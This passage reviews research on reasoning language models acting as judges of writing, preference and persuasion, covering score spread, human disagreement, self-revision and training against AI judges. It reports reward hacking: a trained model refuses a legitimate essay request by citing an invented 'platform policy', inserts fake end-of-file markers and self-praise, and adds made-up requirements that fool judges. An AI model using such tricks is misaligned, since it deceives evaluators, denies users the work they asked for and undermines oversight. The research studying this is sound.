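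*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is a possible exception. It used AI judges to train other models on tasks without checkable answers, and judges that thought for longer produced better models. But its gold standard was another judge, so the result depends on how good that judge's taste was.

Very few of these tests are purely evaluative. A purely evaluative test would use pairs without factual or grammatical faults, take human preferences as labels, and run the same judge with reasoning on and off. The three collections that Zhang and colleagues used contain about 5,400 pairs, of which roughly a quarter are general chat or everyday requests, and none of their categories is for fiction or poetry. The closest to a purely evaluative test is the one of Qwen3-32B on WritingPreferenceBench, where the small advantage of reasoning could easily be due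 to chance.

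## What reasoning does to judgments on which people disagree

A benchmark that marks verdicts right or wrong gives a judge the same credit for choosing a story that 51 of 100 readers prefer as for choosing one that 95 prefer, so its accuracy score doesn't measure whether the judge can tell a close call from a clear one. Reasoning might help the judge tell them apart by bringing up the considerations that divide readers, or it might make the judge equally sure of both verdicts.

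### Average scores and likeliest scores

Before a language model writes a score, it gives every possible score a probability. Suppose an AI judge rates stories from 1 to 9 and gives two of them these probabilities:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Likeliest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 25% | 30% | 0% | 45% | 7 | 5.65 |
| Story B | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 6 | 6.30 |

Comparing only the most likely scores would favour A, but B has the higher average because there is a 55% chance that the judge would give A only a 4 or a 5.

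Now suppose the judge first writes a short explanation that focuses on A's strong opening. The probability that it gives A a 7 might then rise to 95%, with the other 5% on a 5. If B's probabilities become just as concentrated, with 95% on a 6 and 5% on a 7, the averages are 6.9 for A and 6.05 for B. A now wins by either method, and the probabilities barely reflect the judge's earlier doubts about A.

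A different explanation might have focused on A's weak ending and led to a score of 4. The spread of scores after one explanation can therefore be much narrower than the spread across many. For example, if a judge is certain of a 7 after half of its explanations and certain of a 5 after the other half, its scores have no spread after any single explanation.

### Short explanations and narrower scores

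Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this narrowing in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. GPT-4o and three small open models judged chatbot answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench, another collection of questions with human verdicts. The models gave their scores either immediately or after a short explanation. On RewardBench, explaining first reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original nine-point scale.

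When Wang and colleagues used average scores to pick the better answer, the judges did better without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. The difference was tiny for GPT-4o when it scored answers one at a time. It got 88.0% on RewardBench without explanations and 87.4% with them, and did slightly better with them on MT-Bench. The small models did 7 to 11 points better on RewardBench without explanations.

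Across the four models, skipping the explanation added 6.5 points on average when the researchers used the judge's average score, but only 1.4 points when they used its most likely score. Explanations seem to have done harm mostly by removing useful information from the spread of scores, rather than by leading the judges to worse conclusions. That information matters most when the most likely score is the same for both answers. Without explanations, GPT-4o produced such ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and its average scores identified the better answer in 72% of them.

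The small models often needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two answers directly. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. That is far worse than guessing, so the model was probably failing to do the task at all. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3.5 points. When Prometheus instead scored both answers in one reply, it reached 80.9% without any explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring each answer already works as an intermediate reasoning step.

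None of these models was trained to reason at length, and all of them date from 2024. Long thinking made Jayarao and colleagues' small Qwen3 judge more accurate on the same benchmark, so short explanations are a poor guide to the effect of long reasoning. The accuracy figures also don't measure performance where opinion is divided, because they cover only pairs with a single label or a unanimous human verdict. In a separate analysis of pairs with several human verdicts, GPT-4o's scores were only slightly more spread out where people disagreed (a correlation of about 0.2, with or without an explanation).

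### Swapping reasoning between models

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of questions that 100 people had each answered. In two of the collections, the question is whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about this. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), the passage is "yeah i can believe that" and the statement is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators thought the statement followed, and two thought it did neither.

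Seven open reasoning models wrote chains of thought about the questions. Chen and colleagues then gave each chain of thought to all seven models and recorded the probability each model assigned to every answer. If these probabilities depended only on the text, all seven models would assign the same ones after reading the same chain of thought.

The models agreed on the most likely answer. In one collection, all seven scored 64.4% after reading a Qwen model's reasoning and 67.2% after reading an OpenAI model's. The reasoning text accounted for about 99% of the variance in accuracy. But how the models divided probability among the answers depended mostly on which model was reading. The model reading the text accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in how far the probabilities were from the human ones, and the text itself for 9% to 22%.

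The text's influence on the most likely answer may come partly from its last few lines. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, the text accounted for 4% to 42% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the collection. This rose to 44% to 84% when they cut it off nine-tenths of the way through. A chain of thought usually ends by naming an answer, so the readers may just have copied it.

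Reasoning nevertheless brought the probabilities closer to the human ones in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and collection, sometimes even when accuracy fell. In one collection, for example, the Qwen model's accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%, but its distance from the human distribution shrank from 0.093 to 0.080, where 0 would be a perfect match. Reading another model's reasoning usually helped too. The low percentages of variance attributed to the text mean only that it mattered little whose reasoning a model read. Reasoning could still have helped, because if all seven texts had moved a model equally far towards the human distribution, the choice of text would have accounted for none of the variance.

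A narrower spread of model probabilities can be closer to human opinion when most people agree. Suppose 80% of people choose one answer, 15% another and 5% a third, while a model starts with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. If reasoning changes these to 90%, 8% and 2%, the model moves much closer to the human split. But if people had divided 50%, 45% and 5%, the same change would have moved it further away. An average improvement across many questions could therefore hide a decline on the most divisive ones.

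These questions are also about meaning rather than value. Someone who thinks that a statement doesn't follow from a passage may be reading the passage differently from others.

### Items that divide people

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported results for divisive items separately. Models predicted what share of people would call a post hateful, see a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one of two chatbot answers. The study compared DeepSeek's reasoning models, in five sizes, with ordinary models built from the same base models. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models came closer to the true share in 62% of comparisons. On items where at least a third of people held the minority view, they came closer in only 18%. We would expect this result if reasoning narrows the spread whether or not people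 agree.

Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped. But in 70% of comparisons, ordinary models did better on divisive items when they reasoned step by step first, so reasoning doesn't always hide disagreement. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases and found that the reasoning model usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the instructions the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account. They suspect the reasoning model does this because it was trained on problems with a single right answer.

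A model can score well on their test of divisive items by guessing close to half, even if it can't tell how people will split. The true share was always between a third and two-thirds, so a model that always answered "half" would never have been wrong by more than 17 percentage points. On chatbot preferences, the models' average errors were larger: 27 points for ordinary models without reasoning, 20 with it, and 24 for reasoning models. A small model trained on human labels had an error of only 9 points. But on randomly chosen pairs, it could not predict which ones would divide people (a correlation of 0.003), so it had probably learned to answer close to half for everything. The best large model's correlation was only 0.23.

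Extra computation can help if it is used to average several predictions. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B predicted the distribution of people's answers about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Averaging ten predictions reduced the error by roughly 9% on each task. Having another model grade the reasoning and keep the best-reasoned prediction brought almost no improvement, although the same method worked well on mathematics problems. The closest of the ten predictions had an error at least a third smaller than a typical one, so good predictions were available, but grading the reasoning did little to identify them.

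A chain of thought may also contain more information about disagreement than the final answer does. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ash, who retakes a failed test and redeems themselves. DeepSeek R1 argued that Ash might feel relieved, accomplished or proud before settling on "accomplished". When the researchers extracted the arguments for and against each option and gave them to a model, the model's ranking of the options came closer to people's.

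Some models express doubt when the answer options allow it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models read court opinions and answered questions about them, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. They were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less.

### A missed majority, a hidden split and an unknown reader

A judge can disagree with a reader for three different reasons. The first is that the judge has missed a real majority view, as when 80 of 100 readers prefer story A to story B but the judge chooses B. Longer thinking might correct this if the judge detects what those readers noticed, though repeated verdicts could also strengthen its leaning towards B, as in the voting example.

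Now suppose that 52 people prefer A and the judge predicts that 97 will. A benchmark would mark its choice of A as correct, but its prediction obscures a real split. The judge needs to change its estimate of how many people agree with its verdict, but may not need to change the verdict itself.

Finally, suppose the judge correctly predicts that readers will split 52 to 48 between two stories, and someone asks which story Maria, one of the readers, prefers. The judge can't determine this from the stories alone, however long it thinks, because the answer also depends on information about Maria.

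AI judges often agree with one another, which makes it easy to miss disagreement among people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three human annotators rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. On a scale where 0 means chance, agreement was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the people. Each AI judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. But an average of three people who agree so little is unreliable. If 0.09 is roughly the correlation between two annotators, even a judge whose scores matched the average of a very large group would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of these three.

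Averaging human ratings can also make an AI judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, comparing AI judges with a pooled human label often makes them appear to match or surpass people.

Predicting one person's judgment is harder than predicting a group's average. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency scores from 80 raters. Their average contained almost no noise, yet a single rater's scores correlated with it at only 0.62. A judge that predicted the average perfectly would therefore also correlate at only 0.62 with a single rater's scores.

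A person's earlier judgments can help predict their later ones. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in which teams predicted how particular annotators would label texts. The winning team's system improved greatly when given examples of an annotator's earlier labels, but hardly at all when given their demographic details. On irony, only this system did significantly better than always predicting each annotator's most frequent label. It got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for that baseline. Ruiz and colleagues' reasoning model got 41.4% wrong, even with voting over repeated attempts. The competition tested only annotators whose earlier labels were in the training data, so new readers would be harder to predict.

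### Why predictions stop at 66%

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a much larger attempt to predict individual choices. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, had 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talk to pairs of anonymous chatbots and say which they preferred. The results up to June 2026 include 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Prolific could predict the winner from the conversations about 66% of the time.

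Having an AI judge compare the two conversations changed this by about a point, even when the judge saw the rater's past reasoning. Prolific then had a model explain people's choices, turned the explanations into a list of features, and scored the conversations on those features without revealing which one people had chosen. Adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. Prolific concluded that the explanations were rationalizations, though they had sounded convincing.

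The remaining 34% could come entirely from differences in taste or largely from the predictor's mistakes. Suppose people would divide 80 to 20 on half the pairs and 52 to 48 on the other half. A predictor that knew the majority view on every pair would be right 66% of the time, and further thought about the conversations could not improve that. Now suppose that on every pair 90% of people would agree, but the predictor finds the majority view on only 70% of pairs. It would also be right 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), but better judgment could raise that to 90%.

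We can't tell from Prolific's votes which is closer to the truth, because people chose their own topics and each conversation was judged only by the person who had it. Prolific also notes that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in people's ratings, and thinks the similarity to the 66% figure is probably not a coincidence. But a share of variance and a share of correct guesses are different quantities, so their similarity is weak evidence of a natural limit.

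People differ in stable ways. A rater's history helped predict whether they would choose a winner or call a tie, and each rater tended to weigh the chatbots' qualities similarly from one comparison to the next. But these patterns didn't help much in predicting which chatbot a rater would choose.

Prolific doesn't claim that the unexplained part is noise, and plans to have the same people make the same comparisons twice. If they chose the same winner 80% of the time, and all their choices were equally consistent, each person would pick their usual favourite about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. No predictor could do better than 89%, so 11 of the 34 unexplained points would be noise. The other 23 would come from both majority views that the predictor missed and differences between individuals. To separate those, Prolific would need several people to judge the same conversations.

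Even when people differ consistently in their judgments, the differences may include errors of judgment. An editor who always buys the most ornate story, for example, would make the same choices a second time.

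## Longer thinking while writing and revising

An editor who overrates ornate prose does some harm by choosing the worse of two finished stories, but could do more by sending a plain story back for a rewrite, because the author might fill it with metaphors. AI models also plan, criticize and rewrite their own texts, and developers use AI judges to train models that write. In both cases, a wrong standard changes the writing itself, and longer thinking creates more opportunities for such changes.

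### Do reasoning models write better stories?

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories. The two stories in each pair shared a premise, but one was written by a reasoning model and the other by an earlier or non-reasoning model from the same company. Seven English and psychology undergraduates read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story on each of five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and then overall. A panel of Llama and Qwen models scored each story separately on the same five qualities.

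| Pairing (20 pairs each) | Readers' votes for the reasoning model (95% interval) | Pairs in which the AI judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, default reasoning, and GPT-4o | 60.0% (43% to 78%) | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, and GPT-4o | 62.9% (46% to 81%) | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | 42.9% (27% to 58%) | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the readers may have had no real preference for either kind of model.

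The 55.2% is a share of votes and the 98.3% is a share of pairs, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the judge was biased. If 55 of every 100 readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority would choose that story every time. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of bias, because the judge agreed with the majority of readers in only 30% of them. In one pair, it chose R1's story although all seven readers preferred V3's.

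Style may explain part of the judge's preference. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of about the same length, so something else in their stories must have affected the judge's scores.

Agreement among the readers was barely above chance, with an average score of 0.07. Individual readers preferred the reasoning model in 37% to 80% of pairs. The researchers think this reflects real differences in taste, because readers seemed to weigh the five qualities differently. For example, one reader called a story "very nonsensical", while another found it "very cute". All seven readers agreed on three pairs, which suggests to the researchers that readers can recognize a clear difference in quality. However, seven people choosing at random would agree on about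 one pair in 60, so three is only slightly more than chance would produce.

Only the two GPT-5 settings show what happens when the same model thinks for longer. At the higher setting, GPT-5 used about half again as many reasoning tokens, roughly 11,600 instead of 7,800. Its share of the votes rose by 2.9 points, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. GPT-5 also faced a new set of GPT-4o stories at each setting, so the rise could have come from the change in competing stories.

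The other comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. R1 and V3 started from the same base model, but R1's later training changed its style as well as its reasoning. All four models were released in 2024 and 2025.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. With thinking on, its score from AI judges on a writing benchmark rose from 71.2 to 71.8, while its score on competition mathematics rose from 20.9 to 67.3. Two other comparisons, each between a thinking and a non-thinking model from the same family, also showed gains of less than a point on writing.

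The models' chains of thought suggest why they gained so little. On mathematics problems, the models often checked their answers and went back to fix mistakes. Before writing, they mostly made plans and rarely looked for faults in them. If this is the reason, training them to criticize and revise their drafts might help, but they would still have to decide what counts as a fault.

### An essay and its admiring judge

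*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed how such revision can go wrong. Reward hacking means getting a higher score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 played both author and judge, using 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications.

The judge read an essay and a list of criteria covering grammar, depth, detail and style, then wrote comments and gave scores from 1 to 10. The author used these to rewrite the essay, and the judge assessed the new version. They repeated this until the author had rewritten the essay five times. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version on the same criteria, and nobody saw more than one version of the same essay.

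The judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. With further rewriting, the judge's scores rose well above the readers', and the readers' scores fell in the last round. Readers saw continued improvement only in grammar. On the other criteria, their scores stopped rising after one rewrite or eventually fell.

In one essay, a student describes walking to school through a storm to lead a choral speaking practice that hardly anyone attends. The sky brightens, but the student feels "a shadow enveloping me". GPT-3.5 changed this to "a pervasive sense of disappointment and frustration lingered within me". The original ended with a joke, with the student casually mentioning that the team had finished in the top three after all. The second rewrite followed the joke with two sentences about the importance of trust and inspiration. The judge had asked for deeper reflection and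 raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the scores for depth and detail.

When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each version without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the readers', so the judge was capable of scoring essays. They also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge were shown. The judge's scores diverged from the readers' when both were shown the same number of rounds, and diverged further when that number was three instead of one. When one was shown more rounds than the other, the divergence was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads the author and judge to misinterpret the criteria in the same way.

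This is a reason to worry about reasoning models, although Pan and colleagues didn't test any. A model that drafts, criticizes and redrafts within one chain of thought can see all its earlier drafts and criticisms when it judges a new draft. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the same experiment. The scores it gave were still too high in the middle rounds, but readers' scores also rose towards the end.

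### More rounds of revision

Later experiments mostly support the finding that the first revision helps most. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote a story and another edited it. The scores given by all five models used as editors rose over the rounds, mostly in the early ones. These rising scores don't establish that the stories got better, because in Pan and colleagues' experiment the judge's scores also rose while readers saw little improvement.

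Sometimes even the AI judge's scores fall. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. When it kept refining its own text, its coherence scores levelled off and then declined, probably because it had accumulated so much earlier text. Its scores kept rising with another method, which showed it all its earlier attempts and their scores.

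*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly revised its own answers on a question-answering test, it gained almost nothing after the first pass. Showing it another model's answer didn't lead to lasting improvement either, even though the two models made different mistakes on about 30% of the questions. The paper recommends using the computation for separate new attempts or outside checks instead.

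### Training against a judge that reasons

A model that revises an essay five times has five chances to learn what its judge scores highly. In reinforcement learning it has many thousands, and each high score changes how it writes afterwards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that judges that thought for longer trained models that another AI judge rated higher, but people who read the models' answers could see that many were useless.

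The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as a substitute for human preferences. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these small judges gave only a score, while others learned to imitate gpt-oss's reasoning and wrote out reasons before scoring. The researchers then trained three other models by rewarding answers that the small judges scored highly, and used gpt-oss to score the results.

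Most of the models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got full marks from those judges, while gpt-oss gave the same answers lower and lower scores. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges, gpt-oss's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply, because the models had learned a trick. In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits a person should change to become successful. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing essays. It then wrote a line to mark the end of its answer, followed by a note praising the refusal and then the text of the policy, which it had made up. In its reasoning, gpt-oss treated the policy as real, and it gave the answer a 9.

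The researchers read 100 of this model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The judge already had instructions to mark down any answer designed to win a high score, and adding more specific warnings didn't help.

The researchers trained another copy of the Llama model with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. They then tested it on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the small model came first with 99.2%, ahead of much larger models such as OpenAI's o3 (89.3%) and Gemini 2.5 (88.8%). After the benchmark's correction for style, it came second with 90.8%, behind o3 with 92.4%.

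Its answers contained false end-of-file markers and repeated praise for themselves. They also added invented requirements to the user's request, ones they met but the opponent had never seen. GPT-4.1 often treated these requirements as real and marked the opponent down for ignoring them.

These outcomes would have been hard to predict from the small judges' accuracy. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss slightly less than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion did (0.86 compared with 0.88), yet gpt-oss gave high scores only to models trained with the reasoning judge. Longer reasoning strengthened the effect. Among judges that wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens before scoring, the one that wrote the most generally produced the models that gpt-oss scored highest.

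Reasoning alone was not enough, though. Some reasoning judges had been trained only on gpt-oss's scores, not its reasons, and models trained with those judges ended up with low scores from gpt-oss, as did models trained with non-reasoning judges. This may be because a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss also learns its weaknesses, so a trick that earns an undeserved high score from the small judge also works on gpt-oss.

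If so, the reasoning judges made reward hacking harder to detect rather than stopping it. A developer could catch the tricks that worked on non-reasoning judges by scoring the answers with gpt-oss as well. Someone had to read the answers to catch the invented policies, though these were absurd enough for any reader to notice. If a model learned to write slightly more florid prose because its judge scored it higher, a developer might read 100 answers and see nothing wrong.

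### How a flawed judge misleads a writer

Searching for the text a judge scores highest tends to turn up text on which the judge and readers disagree. Suppose an author revises an essay to please the judge from the earlier example, who weights originality at 0.3 and clarity at 0.7 when the weights should be reversed.

| Version | Originality | Clarity | Judge's score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
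| First draft | 7 | 4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Author untangles confusing sentences | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Author replaces strange images with familiar phrases | 5 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Author replaces more of them | 4 | 10 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

The first revision improves the essay by either standard. Once the author has fixed the obvious faults, the only way to please the judge further is to give up some originality for clarity, which makes the essay worse. Similarly, readers in Pan and colleagues' experiment saw most of the improvement in the first rewrite. A judge who thinks for longer but gives clarity and originality the same weights will only guide the author towards the last version more reliably.

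Random errors also mislead a writer who produces many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 drafts vary in quality, and the judge's errors vary by the same amount. The winning draft will appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than average but will be only about 1.3 better, because the writer has selected for lucky errors as well as for quality. A perfect judge would have found a draft 1.9 better. Averaging the scores from several readings of each draft would recover some of this loss.

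A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that models can learn to give answers that convince a judge without being right, and that these answers also mislead judges from other model families.

Revising to please an AI judge could also lead a writer towards nonsense. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) reports that the models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on.

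A judge's bias can also affect what people choose to write about. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored scientific papers over several rounds as a model helped revise them. Scores generally went up, but most of the human-written papers that still scored fairly low after six rounds were about the limitations or risks of some technology. Human reviewers had given such papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and a leading machine-learning conference had accepted several of them. Researchers who wanted good scores from these AI reviewers would learn to avoid writing about limitations and risks.

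### When revision does help

The mechanism is least harmful when something other than the judge's taste determines whether a change is an improvement. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models revised projects using feedback from AI graders, including GPT-6 Sol. In the second round, scores rose in 105 of 147 runs and fell in 18. In the third, they rose in 77 and fell in 35.

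Some of this improvement came from grading rules that could give a whole project a zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave zero to seven of the 21 first submissions it graded, which left a lot of room for improvement. Scores rose by an average of 32 points on the projects it graded and by 14 points on those GPT-6 Sol graded.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to find and fix faults in its writing as it thought. To make the training examples, a judge model commented on drafts, and a writer model rephrased the comments as its own thoughts before revising. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the judge's score. Training on 3,000 of these examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on a writing benchmark from 71.8 to 80.7. Training on the finished texts alone raised it to only 76.7, so the model seems to have learned from the revision process as well as from the finished texts.

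About 30% of the helpful revisions on that benchmark fixed errors of fact or logic or added something the user had asked for. On research reports, where the model could compare its draft with source documents, the share was about 59%. The remaining revisions improved more general qualities, such as clarity and depth. Liu and colleagues checked their judging criteria against human opinion, but AI judges gave the final scores. We can be fairly confident that correcting a citation made a report better, but less confident that adding depth did, since GPT-3.5 spoiled the student's joke while supposedly adding depth.

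Feedback from people with good taste can help with these qualities, which are harder to check. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs edited by trained writers to train one set of models to make similar edits and a separate reward model to recognize the better version. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 then wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and the editing models produced 20 revisions of each. The researchers discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the draft.

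Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text, with 1 as the best. First drafts had an average rank of 2.26, randomly chosen revisions averaged 2.09, and the revisions that the reward model scored highest averaged 1.58. Revision alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose among the revisions.

Writers agreed with the reward model more often when its scores for two versions were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scored version only 55% of the time when the scores differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore replace a draft only when the reward model scores the revision much higher.

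But the people who edited the training paragraphs and those who ranked the results both came largely from graduate creative-writing programmes. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that a model can learn that community's taste well enough to please its other members. The lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, who preferred AI-written passages to those by trained writers, might have ranked the revisions differently.

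Models can sometimes give each other useful feedback without a human example to follow. In *LLM Review* (2026), several small models wrote stories and commented on one another's work in a blind review. People rated the stories about 4 out of 5 on average, almost exactly as the AI judge had, so there was no sign of inflated scores in this case. More rounds improved only some qualities of the stories, and adding reviewers made every quality worse, perhaps because the writers had too many comments to deal with.

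## Judging what persuades

An argument is good if its claims are true and support its conclusion. It is effective if it persuades its audience or strengthens their agreement, a definition from earlier research used in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025). Someone revising an opinion piece may want either quality, and the two aims can conflict. An invented statistic makes an argument worse but may persuade readers who don't check it, while a careful argument full of qualifications may persuade hardly anyone.

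Whether an argument persuades people is a factual question, which researchers can answer by measuring people's opinions before and after they read or hear it. Thinking longer about the argument may not answer the question, because the text doesn't show how its audience will react.

### Predicting which reply changed someone's mind

On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One poster, for example, argued that calzones are better than pizza because they are easier to carry and stay warm for longer. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a mark called a delta. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 807 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair came from the same discussion and were similar in content, but only one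 had won a delta.

When models saw both replies at once, they mostly chose the second, so the researchers had them score each reply separately from 1 to 10. From the replies alone, the five models picked the winner in 54–57% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing them the original post as well raised this to 59–62%. The table compares other methods that also included the post.

| Model | Score only | Score, then explanation | Average after six general analyses | Average after analysing six strategies |
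|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62.0% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.8% | 61.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 59.0% | 60.4% | not tested | 60.6% |

Asking for an explanation after the score lowered accuracy in three models and raised it in two. The content of the explanation could not have affected the score, but the request for one might have. All four models that tried six general analyses of the reply before scoring it did worse than when they simply gave a score.

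The last column shows the method that Labruna and colleagues proposed. For each of six persuasion strategies, the model analyses how a reply uses the strategy and then scores the reply. The strategies are attacking someone's reputation, justifying a claim, oversimplifying, distracting the reader, calling for action and using manipulative wording. The method beat the simple score in four of the five models, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. With 807 pairs, differences that small could be due to chance. The researchers also chose, for each model, the strategy prompt that had worked best on practice pairs, which may have given their method an advantage.

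The comparison with six general analyses is more informative because both methods average six scores and use prompts of similar length. Naming the strategies did better in all four models, by 0.1 to 5.2 points, so the benefit can't come only from averaging out noise.

One possible reason is that a fixed list makes separate scores comparable. Without one, a model might discuss the evidence in one reply and the tone of the other, and give scores that measure different things. The list also includes several tactics that make an argument worse but may make it more effective. A model asked for a general critique may concentrate on whether the argument is sound instead of whether it persuaded. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

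Even the best of these methods was wrong on more than a third of pairs. Some of those pairs may be unpredictable, since a delta records one poster's reaction, and a different poster might have found the other reply more convincing.

### The effect of emotion

Chen and Eger tested whether models react to emotional arguments as people do. They started with 250 pairs of English or German arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be plainer and the plain one to be more emotional, keeping the content nearly the same. Five people then judged which argument they found more convincing in each original pair and in three pairs that used the rewritten versions.

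In more than half of cases, changing how emotional an argument was didn't change a person's verdict on it. When it did, the effect depended on the subject. More emotion helped more often than it hurt in arguments from parliamentary debates, but hurt about twice as often as it helped in a set of German arguments about statements such as "sharks can get cancer".

Most of the 11 models showed the same overall tendencies. Their verdicts usually didn't change, and when they did, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt it. But the models were poor at predicting which argument people would prefer in a particular pair. GPT-4o did best in English, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing among the three possible verdicts (either argument or a tie) gives about 0.33.

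A model can match people's overall tendencies without identifying which arguments cause them. Suppose emotion leaves people's verdicts unchanged in 60% of cases, helps in 23% and hurts in 17%. A model that gave these three answers at the same rates, but at random, would agree with people only 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.23² + 0.17²).

All five people gave the same verdict on only 4.5% to 16% of pairs, depending on the dataset, so some of the models' apparent errors may reflect noisy labels. The people reported which argument they found convincing, which isn't the same as changing their minds. The models were also older ones without long reasoning.

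Asking for explanations made little difference to most models' overall tendencies. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model, which marked emotional arguments down more often when the prompt included a sample explanation that criticized an argument for logical fallacies. The researchers suspect the sample led these two models to treat emotion as a fallacy. If so, it made them judge whether an argument was good, although they had been asked whether people would find it convincing.

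### AI judges in hard legal cases

An argument may also have to persuade a model. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so no case had an uncontroversial right answer. Suttle and Lillis argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion but shouldn't decide a case by which side has the better advocate.

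Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Each AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored how well they argued. A judge is more persuadable when an advocate's share of wins is further from half.

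All 20 judges could be persuaded to some extent, counting different reasoning settings as separate judges. On average, the advocate that a judge favoured in a pairing won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most lopsided pairings, the favoured advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

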